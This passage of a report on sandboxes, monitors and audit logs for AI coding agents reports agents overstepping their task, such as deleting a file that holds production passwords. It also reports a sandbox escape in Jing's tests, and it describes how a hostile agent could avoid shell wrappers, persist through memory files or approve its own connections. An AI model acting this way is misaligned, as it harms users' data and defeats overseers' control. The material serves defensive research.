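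The combined score, however, leaves out utility under attack, which fell on AgentDyn from 55.5% without a defense to 37.1% with Kairos. In an open-ended task, later steps often need the result of an earlier one, and Kairos may be holding that earlier effect. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The repair job could have the same difficulty if Kairos held back a request whose result the next step needed.

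Kairos and Progent performed about equally well on AutoDojo. Progent let through slightly fewer attacks and Kairos completed slightly more tasks, but the figures come from different test set-ups. Attacks on Kairos succeeded three times as often on AutoDojo as on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attacker may not account for all of the increase, because the agent also differed.

#### What the simulations leave out

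The main weakness of these results is that none of the attacks tested Kairos's isolation boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools as objects in a program's memory, so there are no real files or network connections to intercept. Hempel and colleagues replaced the tool code with an adapter that turns each tool call into an outgoing event and its result into an incoming one. Kairos's policy, value matching and judge then processed these events as usual.

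The adapter also made the decisions easier. Each simulated call named its tool and arguments, and the policy specified for each tool whether its effect was reversible and which argument contained the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos would have only file operations and web requests, so the experiments did not test the semantic gap. Kairos may do worse on real traffic, and these figures don't show by how much.

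Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos with policies that contained no rules for refusing an effect outright, because they didn't want to block attacks they already knew about. This put Kairos at a disadvantage, since an operator would normally write some rules of that kind.

Other limits affect how far the results extend:

- Each configuration ran once. Differences of a point or two, such as the one between Kairos and Progent on AutoDojo, could disappear in a second run.
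- AutoDojo's attacker only learns whether an attack succeeded. The attacker that Hempel and colleagues assume in their threat model also knows Kairos's design, the operator's policy and the judge. They treat 8.8% as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.
- The benchmarks count only goals that an attacker planted. They give no information about an agent that causes harm by its own decision or through carelessness.

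### What each layer contributes

Jing's separation-of-duties study starts with a dangerous action that the agent has already proposed. Jing built a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the log.

The test set has 313 cases. Of these, 54 are ordinary work, 74 are openly dangerous, and 122 are dangerous actions in disguise, written so that a check on the command's text might not recognize them. Another 31 misuse an approval or change a file after approval, and 32 break part of the system to see whether it fails safely. Jing fixed the set before testing any version and then compared eight configurations. The table shows, for five of them, the share of disguised actions that got through and the share of ordinary tasks that the system refused.

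| Configuration | Disguised actions that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file's exact bytes before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

(The first column covers the 117 disguised actions that could have run at all. It counts a request for approval as permission, since an agent working alone might approve its own request.)

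The last two steps each add one mechanism, first a byte check and then a sandbox. The byte check was meant to stop changes made after approval, and it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to the disguised actions. The sandbox then stopped about three quarters of the disguised actions that the gate had let through. Because the sandbox blocks the result of a forbidden action, it doesn't have to recognize every way of expressing that action, as a gate that reads commands does.

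Every refusal of an ordinary task came from the sandbox. The gate's rules permitted work in a temporary directory where the sandbox blocked the agent from writing, so the gate approved some tasks that then failed. Jing could have avoided some of these refusals by giving both layers the same list of permitted directories. The raw result was 20.4%, which Jing corrected to 11.1% by removing five refusals caused by an error in the evaluation.

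#### Modeled and real sandboxes

That error was possible because Jing predicted the sandbox's behavior for most cases instead of running them. To check the predictions, Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions in the real sandbox. Of the 66 with a clear outcome, five (7.6%) took effect, and the sandbox or the approval step refused the rest.

The close match with the predicted 7.7% is a coincidence, because the five actions predicted to succeed were not the five that did. Three of the actual successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and files the agent had created spoiled the result of a fourth. Only one was a true escape, in which the agent deleted a file outside its workspace without any refusal. This contradicted the model's incorrect assumption that a sandbox that prevents writing to a location also prevents deleting there.

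Jing then ran the same actions with the sandbox switched off. In 88 valid pairs, 45 actions that had been stopped with the sandbox on now ran, and none that had run before was stopped. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the actions actually ran. The setting that removed the sandbox also removed the approval requirement, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference, though the approval step accounted for only four refusals in the first run.

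The experiment also showed that such tests need their own containment. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two of the actions reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and excluded actions of that kind from the next attempt.

#### Faults that looked like good results

The tests found four faults in Jing's system that a design review had not. Two were the faulty approvals, which an agent could use twice or apply to a file it had since replaced. A third was a programming error that made the gate fail on two kinds of request. Because the gate treats any failure as a refusal, the error made the system appear stricter than it was and could not be detected from the attack figures. A benchmark that counted only blocked attacks would have given the system a better score because of this error.

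Jing built the system, wrote the cases and ran everything on one Windows machine, so the percentages may not hold on other systems. The sandbox finding is more likely to hold elsewhere because it agrees with the reasoning behind boundary monitors.

### Can someone reconstruct what happened?

#### Records that go missing

The fourth fault concerned the log. When Jing's system handled one action at a time, the log contained the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing entry for every action. When several processes wrote to it at once, records disappeared without an error:

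| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Coding agents often start sub-agents that work in parallel, so this load is realistic. After Jing made the processes take turns, no losses occurred in further tests with up to eight processes. Damaged lines remained a problem because the program that reads the log skips them silently unless a separate check counts them. A developer who tests a log with a single agent and a short job would miss both faults.

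#### Two observers

A test of agents also needs a reliable record of what the agents did, or it will miss some of the behavior it is supposed to measure. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than the user asked when nobody is attacking. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory, and some agents also delete an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. An ordinary test would count this as a success because the directory is tidy.

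Qu and colleagues recorded each run with two observers. The first, a set of wrappers around common shell commands, logs the time, arguments and directory of each call. It misses an agent's built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, because these don't go through the shell. The second observer therefore collects the events that each agent product reports about itself, and a small adapter converts them to the same format. Snapshots of all files before and after the run provide a further check, since a deleted file is missing from the second snapshot whichever tool removed it.

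Fixed rules are then applied to the stored record to determine whether the agent overstepped. Researchers can change a rule and apply it to old runs without rerunning the agents. To check the rules, a person independently judged 50 runs. The rules flagged every run that the person considered overeager, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. If the person worked from the same record, neither judgment would account for an action that both observers missed. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts still don't cover some actions that bypass the shell.

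The study covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs with four agent products. How often an agent overstepped depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often the agent overstepped. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that list. In the larger set, where other features also varied, the difference was 2.6 percentage points. Even so, a test that lists the agent's limits in the prompt may make it look more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

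Both observers work well for agents with no reason to hide. A hostile agent could avoid the wrappers, and the event stream comes from the agent's own software. A log at the isolation boundary is harder to evade, but its coverage depends on the design. Airlock's log includes the files the agent opens to read, while Tracekit Box's does not. An auditor with both a boundary log and the agent's own reports can check them for contradictions.

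#### From a complete record to an explanation

Even with a complete record, an investigator may not be able to tell why something went wrong. Suppose the developer in the repair job tells the agent not to touch release.sh, and the agent changes it an hour later. The boundary log would show the write, but it might not show that the agent's software had shortened the conversation in the meantime and dropped the developer's instruction.

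Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that many failures begin where the software moves information between the model's input, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. In one test they cite, programs that shorten conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls don't record what the software dropped or where a remembered statement originally came from.

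The cited results on tracing failures back to their causes are discouraging. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent jobs, the best of the first three methods researchers tried identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. In another study, researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Both studies used ordinary agent logs. Airlock and Tracekit Box already record decisions and policies, which should make causes easier to find, but better automated methods may matter just as much.

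Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the source of information at each point where it moves, along with its hash before and after and any active user constraints. They tested this on 240 multi-step runs with faults they had introduced. They report that the records could be used to identify the original causes and find violations that logs of tool calls alone did not reveal. Since they chose the faults themselves, the result shows that the records help with failures someone has anticipated.

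Their records also have to come from the agent's framework, because only the framework has this information. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker can't modify the framework, but the boundary designs don't depend on this. An investigator could therefore use the framework's records to form an explanation and the boundary log to check the parts that involve outside effects.

Neither Ghosh nor Hempel and colleagues tested whether their logs are enough for this work. A direct test would hide one harmful action in a long job and give the log to people who had not watched the run. The developers could then measure how long these people took and how often they found the action, identified the text that led to it, and listed everything it had affected.

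## Costs in speed, flexibility and upkeep

An agent spends most of its time waiting for its model, so a monitor can add many small delays before the user notices. Other drawbacks are easier to notice. Idle sandboxes use memory, some tools stop working, and someone has to maintain the rules and logs.

### Delay per operation

Hempel and colleagues timed Kairos's file channel with 4 KB files. They ran the test three times, each with 200 consecutive cycles of creating a file, writing to it, forcing the data onto the disk, reading the file and deleting it. Kairos added an average of 9.62 milliseconds (ms) to each five-operation cycle, or about 1.9 ms per operation. In a test with 50 permitted web requests, the proxy added 1.15 ms per request.

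These delays are much shorter than a model call, which usually takes seconds. But a compiler or package installer can perform thousands of file operations without any model call. At 1.9 ms each, 10,000 operations in the project directory would add 19 seconds. The actual delay depends on the mix of operations, and few programs force data onto the disk as often as this test did.

Judging an effect can take much longer than intercepting it. If Kairos's language model judge takes one second to answer, that equals the delay of about 500 file operations. The judge's calls also raised the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that providers bill for) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

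Airlock's overhead varies greatly with the operation. Abdollahi and colleagues compared it with a single confidential VM that holds both the agent and the supervisor:

| Operation | Change with Airlock |
| --- | --- |
| Exchanging a 64-byte message with the supervisor's side | 12% faster |
| Exchanging a 256 KB message | Takes 2.2 times as long |
| Long transfers over a socket | 51–70% lower throughput |
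| Reading a file already in the agent VM's memory | Within 1% |
| Writing 4 KB directly to the disk | Takes 14% longer |
| Writing 4 KB and waiting until it is safely on the disk | Takes 2.5 times as long |

In the last case, the agent's VM has to send the data to the supervisor's VM, which writes it to the disk before replying. Databases constantly make writes like this, so they would slow down more than compilers. The loss of throughput matters less for downloads, because even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network port can carry.

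### Delay per task

Abdollahi and colleagues also ran 12 everyday agent tasks six times each with and without Airlock. The agent was OpenClaw with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. In the table, local time covers shell commands, file accesses and the framework's own processing, but not model calls or remote tools such as web search.

| Main demand of the task | Model steps | Local time | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
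| Disk | 8.7 → 7.7 | 15.3 → 16.5 s (+8%) | 66.7 → 64.3 s (−4%) |
| Memory and computation | 10.3 → 10.5 | 14.7 → 19.6 s (+33%) | 86.0 → 95.8 s (+11%) |
| Network | 11.2 → 13.3 | 16.5 → 25.9 s (+57%) | 104.3 → 114.1 s (+9%) |
| All | 10.1 → 10.5 | 15.5 → 20.7 s (+33%) | 85.7 → 91.4 s (+7%) |

Airlock added about five seconds of local time per task. Model calls took about 65 seconds with or without it, so the 33% increase in local time raised total time by 7%. If the model were twice as fast, the same delay would raise total time by about 11%.

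The number of steps varied because the model chose a different path in each run. The disk tasks finished sooner with Airlock mainly because the agent took one step fewer. Local time per step is therefore a fairer measure, and it rose by 28%, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so a run in which the agent gave up early would count as fast.

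The board imitates Arm's protected hardware in software, so these figures are only estimates. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because newer interrupt controllers can send a device's signals directly to a virtual machine. The comparison measures the overhead of splitting one confidential VM into two, but not the overhead of moving to confidential VMs in the first place. Part of the slowdown may come from how the test divided the processor, since the single VM had three cores, while with Airlock the agent's VM had two and the supervisor's had one.

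Ghosh has not benchmarked Tracekit Box. The main end-to-end test takes 28.5 seconds, but that includes downloading an image, starting the virtual machine and deliberate waits in several checks, so it can't be used to estimate how long each signed decision takes.

### Logging before acting

With its ledger switched on, Airlock opens a new encrypted web connection only after an outside service has stored the record. This takes 259 ms on average, most of it spent waiting for the service to respond. A task opens 14.6 such connections on average, which gives

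14.6 × 0.259 s ≈ 3.8 s per task.

The measured total rose by about as much, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. Since most of these connections go to the model, a framework that reused one open connection would wait less often and leave fewer records.

File requests are too frequent to delay each one this way. One run made 236,000 of them, and if each had waited 259 ms in turn, the run would have taken about 17 hours. Airlock instead serves each file request immediately and queues a record of it, which added only 0.16 seconds to that run.

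Airlock saves storage by keeping one summary record per open file, but an auditor can tell from it only that the agent read the file, not which parts it read, how often or exactly when. Suppose the agent keeps a customer database open for 20 minutes and contacts a new address halfway through. The summary would not show whether the agent read the customers' details before or after that connection. The missing detail hardly matters for a short source file. An operator could keep detailed records for a few sensitive directories and summaries for everything else.

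More detailed recording need not take much time. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tool that tracks processes and files from inside the operating system's kernel. In a stress test that repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files, it added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time. But if the agent has its own virtual machine, this tool has to run inside that machine, within the agent's reach.

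Logs of model traffic grow especially fast because each request repeats much of the conversation so far. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 8 KB of text. The finished conversation is 1.6 MB, but the 200 requests add up to about 160 MB. Storing only the new part of each request avoids most of this growth but requires more code in the log writer.

### Starting sandboxes and keeping them in memory

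Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for several kinds of sandbox, including their own:

| Sandbox | Start-up time |
| --- | --- |
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or firejail (light Linux sandboxes) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

Anthropic gives a similar figure for Firecracker, under 125 ms. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it ran 30, each in its own Docker container, starting the containers would take nine seconds of every minute. Kairos, Tracekit Box and Airlock avoid this by using one environment for the whole job. Sandlock is fast enough to confine each command separately, but like a container it leaves the whole host kernel in the TCB.

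A sandbox that has started may still lack the packages the job needs. *Readie* (2026) examines 6,833 agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Restoring a snapshot of a prepared sandbox made the sandbox ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, but snapshots from earlier runs often did not suit later runs. An operator who reuses snapshots should take them before any untrusted code has run, because otherwise one job could tamper with the next.

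Images and snapshots also take up disk space. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) compares ways of storing the environments for two large sets of coding tasks. Container images took 295 GB for one set and 605 GB for the other. A system that reuses the host's kernel and stores no full images needed 13.5 GB and 89 GB, but it provides less isolation.

Memory can limit how many agents a host runs at once. Firecracker itself adds less than 5 MiB per virtual machine, but the guest kernel and the agent's programs need much more. *TideSand* (2026) points out that agents use the processor in bursts but keep occupying memory between them. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested agents in Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory, and a simple baseline succeeded in only 20% to 70% of attempts because of memory shortages. Reclaiming memory from virtual machines whose agents were waiting for a model let more agents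 work at once, and the whole workload finished three to four times as fast as with a fixed memory reservation for each agent.

gVisor is slow for programs that make many system calls. According to Anthropic's guide, pure computation runs at normal speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower. In the repair job, gVisor might barely affect a test that mostly calculates, but slow down a package installation with thousands of small files. A virtual machine avoids this particular cost because its own kernel handles most system calls.

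### What no longer works

*SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents using 23 tests of what an agent can do inside them. No sandbox passed every test. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The products serve different purposes, so this is not a general ranking.

Tracekit Box gives up a lot of functionality to keep a complete record. It does not support SSH, UDP, graphics processors, Windows or private image registries. WebSocket connections, which many chat and notification services use for live updates, fail on any host whose traffic the proxy decrypts. Requests for part of a file, which programs use to resume interrupted downloads, fail on those hosts too. The proxy also asks hosts that receive a real credential to send uncompressed replies, so that it can search them for the credential. The lack of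 compression slows large transfers.

Waiting for a person's approval can also make a program fail. Tracekit Box gives the developer two minutes to approve an unlisted address, but in Ghosh's demonstration the download program timed out after five seconds. The developer then has to approve the address for the rest of the job and run the command again.

In Kairos, holding an effect can break later steps. Suppose the agent opens a pull request on GitHub and then tries to comment on it. If Kairos holds the pull request, its stand-in reply cannot contain the number that GitHub would have assigned, so the agent has nothing to attach the comment to.

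Returning work only as a patch suits the repair job well, since the developer would want to read the changes anyway, but it is less suited to longer cooperation. Tracekit Box saves the patch when the virtual machine stops, and it cannot restart that machine. A developer who finds a mistake in the patch has to start a new job, and the agent loses every tool it installed outside the project directory.

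### A fixed core or plug-ins

Suppose the repair job needs a test database that uses its own network protocol. If the core is fixed, its developers have to add a channel for this protocol and release a new version. If the core accepts plug-ins, the operator can write a database module the same day. But that module reads whatever the agent sends and may hold the database password, so it becomes part of the TCB.

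Sandlock combines the two approaches. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which directories a program may write to. For decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs, the application using Sandlock can supply a function in Rust or Python. For example, the function could withdraw network access once the agent has installed its packages and starts the tests. Wang and Zheng warn that a function should not identify commands by name, because hostile code can rename the program. The kernel's rules still apply if the function does rely on names.

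Tracekit Box lets a second agent on the host start and use virtual machines, but only within limits the operator has set. In each request, the agent can ask for fewer hosts or less memory than the operator allowed, but not more, and only a person can apply the changes to the project. The operator therefore reviews one configuration instead of every request. This protection fails if the second agent also has a shell under the same user account, because it could then approve its own connections.

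The job of reviewing an extension falls to different people depending on where the extension runs:

| Extension | Who has to review it | What a mistake could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A channel built into the core | The core's developers | Open a way out for every user of that version |
| A function supplied to Sandlock | The application's developer | Leave the agent with access it no longer needs |
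| An outside service that acts for the agent, such as Anthropic's Git example | The operator who installs it | Misuse the credentials it holds |
| A request that can only narrow the operator's limits | Nobody, once the operator has checked the limits | Make the job fail |

A small team is safer with plug-ins that can only block effects, because the person who writes a plug-in may be its only reviewer.

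### A compromise on one laptop

In 2026, Winninger built a sandbox for one developer's laptop and chose some weaker protections so that the agent could keep its internet access and a shared memory, and the developer could work without much inconvenience.

| Area | Protection kept | Protection relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | A virtual machine for ordinary work | A container when the agent and the user both need the graphics processor |
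| Network | A list of permitted domains, and no access to private networks | No decryption of ordinary web traffic, so the proxy cannot restrict individual pages or actions |
| Files | The agent can only read the original repository and works on a copy | The developer reviews whole branches, usually at the end of the day |
| Model traffic | A proxy reads every prompt and response | The only classifier so far is a prototype |
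| Host | Firewall rules outside the agent's environment | Full trust in the user's account and the administrator |

Winninger chose the container because giving a virtual machine the laptop's only graphics processor would have been too inconvenient. The setup grants access to the processor for one session at a time, but Winninger accepts that it would not contain an attack through the graphics driver.

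Internet access remains useful because the allowlist includes GitHub, package registries and several model providers. The agent can still send private code to those sites, as with any allowlist.

The shared memory has a similar drawback. The agent in Winninger's projects records past failures in a file so that it does not repeat them. Hempel and colleagues cite an attack that used such memory files to persist across sessions. Starting each session from a clean virtual machine does not stop such an attack if the file carries over.

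The sandbox consists of about 1,500 lines of scripts and settings, plus the proxy for model traffic. Winninger claims that the sandbox provides most of the value of larger systems with little inconvenience, but has tested neither its security nor its convenience. The paper recommends replacing most of it with OpenShell, which has more features and better tests, and keeping only the proxy that reads prompts and responses. The compromise is reasonable for one developer who trusts their own account. A company that runs agents for several customers would need stronger separation.

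### Upkeep

A design with virtual machines has at least two kernels to patch. The host's kernel is more urgent to patch because it belongs to the TCB, while the agent's kernel usually does not. Tracekit Box accepts only one version each of Firecracker and the guest kernel, unless the operator supplies local files. This keeps out tampered downloads, but an operator who wants a newer kernel has to provide it or wait for a new release. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12.

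Updates are harder with Airlock because its two virtual machines identify each other by hashes of their software. A new kernel for the supervisor's VM changes that VM's hash and also the hash of the agent's VM, whose start-up parameters include the supervisor's hash. The operator then has to update the policies, and every outsider who checks attestations needs the new hashes.

Allowlists also go out of date. If a package registry moves its files to another domain, installations fail until someone adds the new name. Tracekit Box offers ready-made lists for common registries and model providers, which saves work but makes the operator depend on the project's maintainers. On many cloud machines, the operator also has to block the machine's own public address by hand, because Tracekit Box cannot detect it.

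Small rules can interfere with each other. Winninger's firewall blocks all private addresses, but the sandbox's own proxy has one, so the scripts add two exceptions when a session starts and remove them when it ends. A later edit that removed only the block could give the agent too much access, and one that removed only an exception could leave it with none. A decrypting proxy also requires the operator to install its certificate in every environment the agent uses.

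Logs take up storage even when nothing happens. Airlock's heartbeat, which proves that the ledger is still running, produces 8,640 records a day for an idle agent. Tracekit Box limits each virtual machine's ordinary event file to 256 MiB, which keeps one busy agent from filling the disk.

### The privacy of the logs

If an agent under Kairos sorts a user's email, the decrypted log of its model calls will contain messages from people who never agreed to the logging and may not know the agent exists. Such a log can be more valuable to a thief than any one file the agent used.

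Tracekit Box records a credential's name and destination but never its value. It also removes known credentials from its record of the task, though it can't remove a password that nobody registered. Before computing the hashes it exports, the signer mixes in a random value called a salt. If the hashes had no salt, someone could guess a short text, hash the guess and compare the results.

Airlock records no content, but it sends many of its records to an outside service that never deletes anything. A file's name alone can reveal a patient, a customer or an unannounced product. Nobody can remove that name later, even if the person concerned asks.

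An operator can reduce this conflict by keeping the content in encrypted storage with a deletion date and putting only salted hashes in the permanent log. After deletion, an auditor can still confirm that a record existed and that nobody altered its hash, but can no longer read the record. The operator must therefore choose a date late enough for investigations, which may begin months after the agent has finished.
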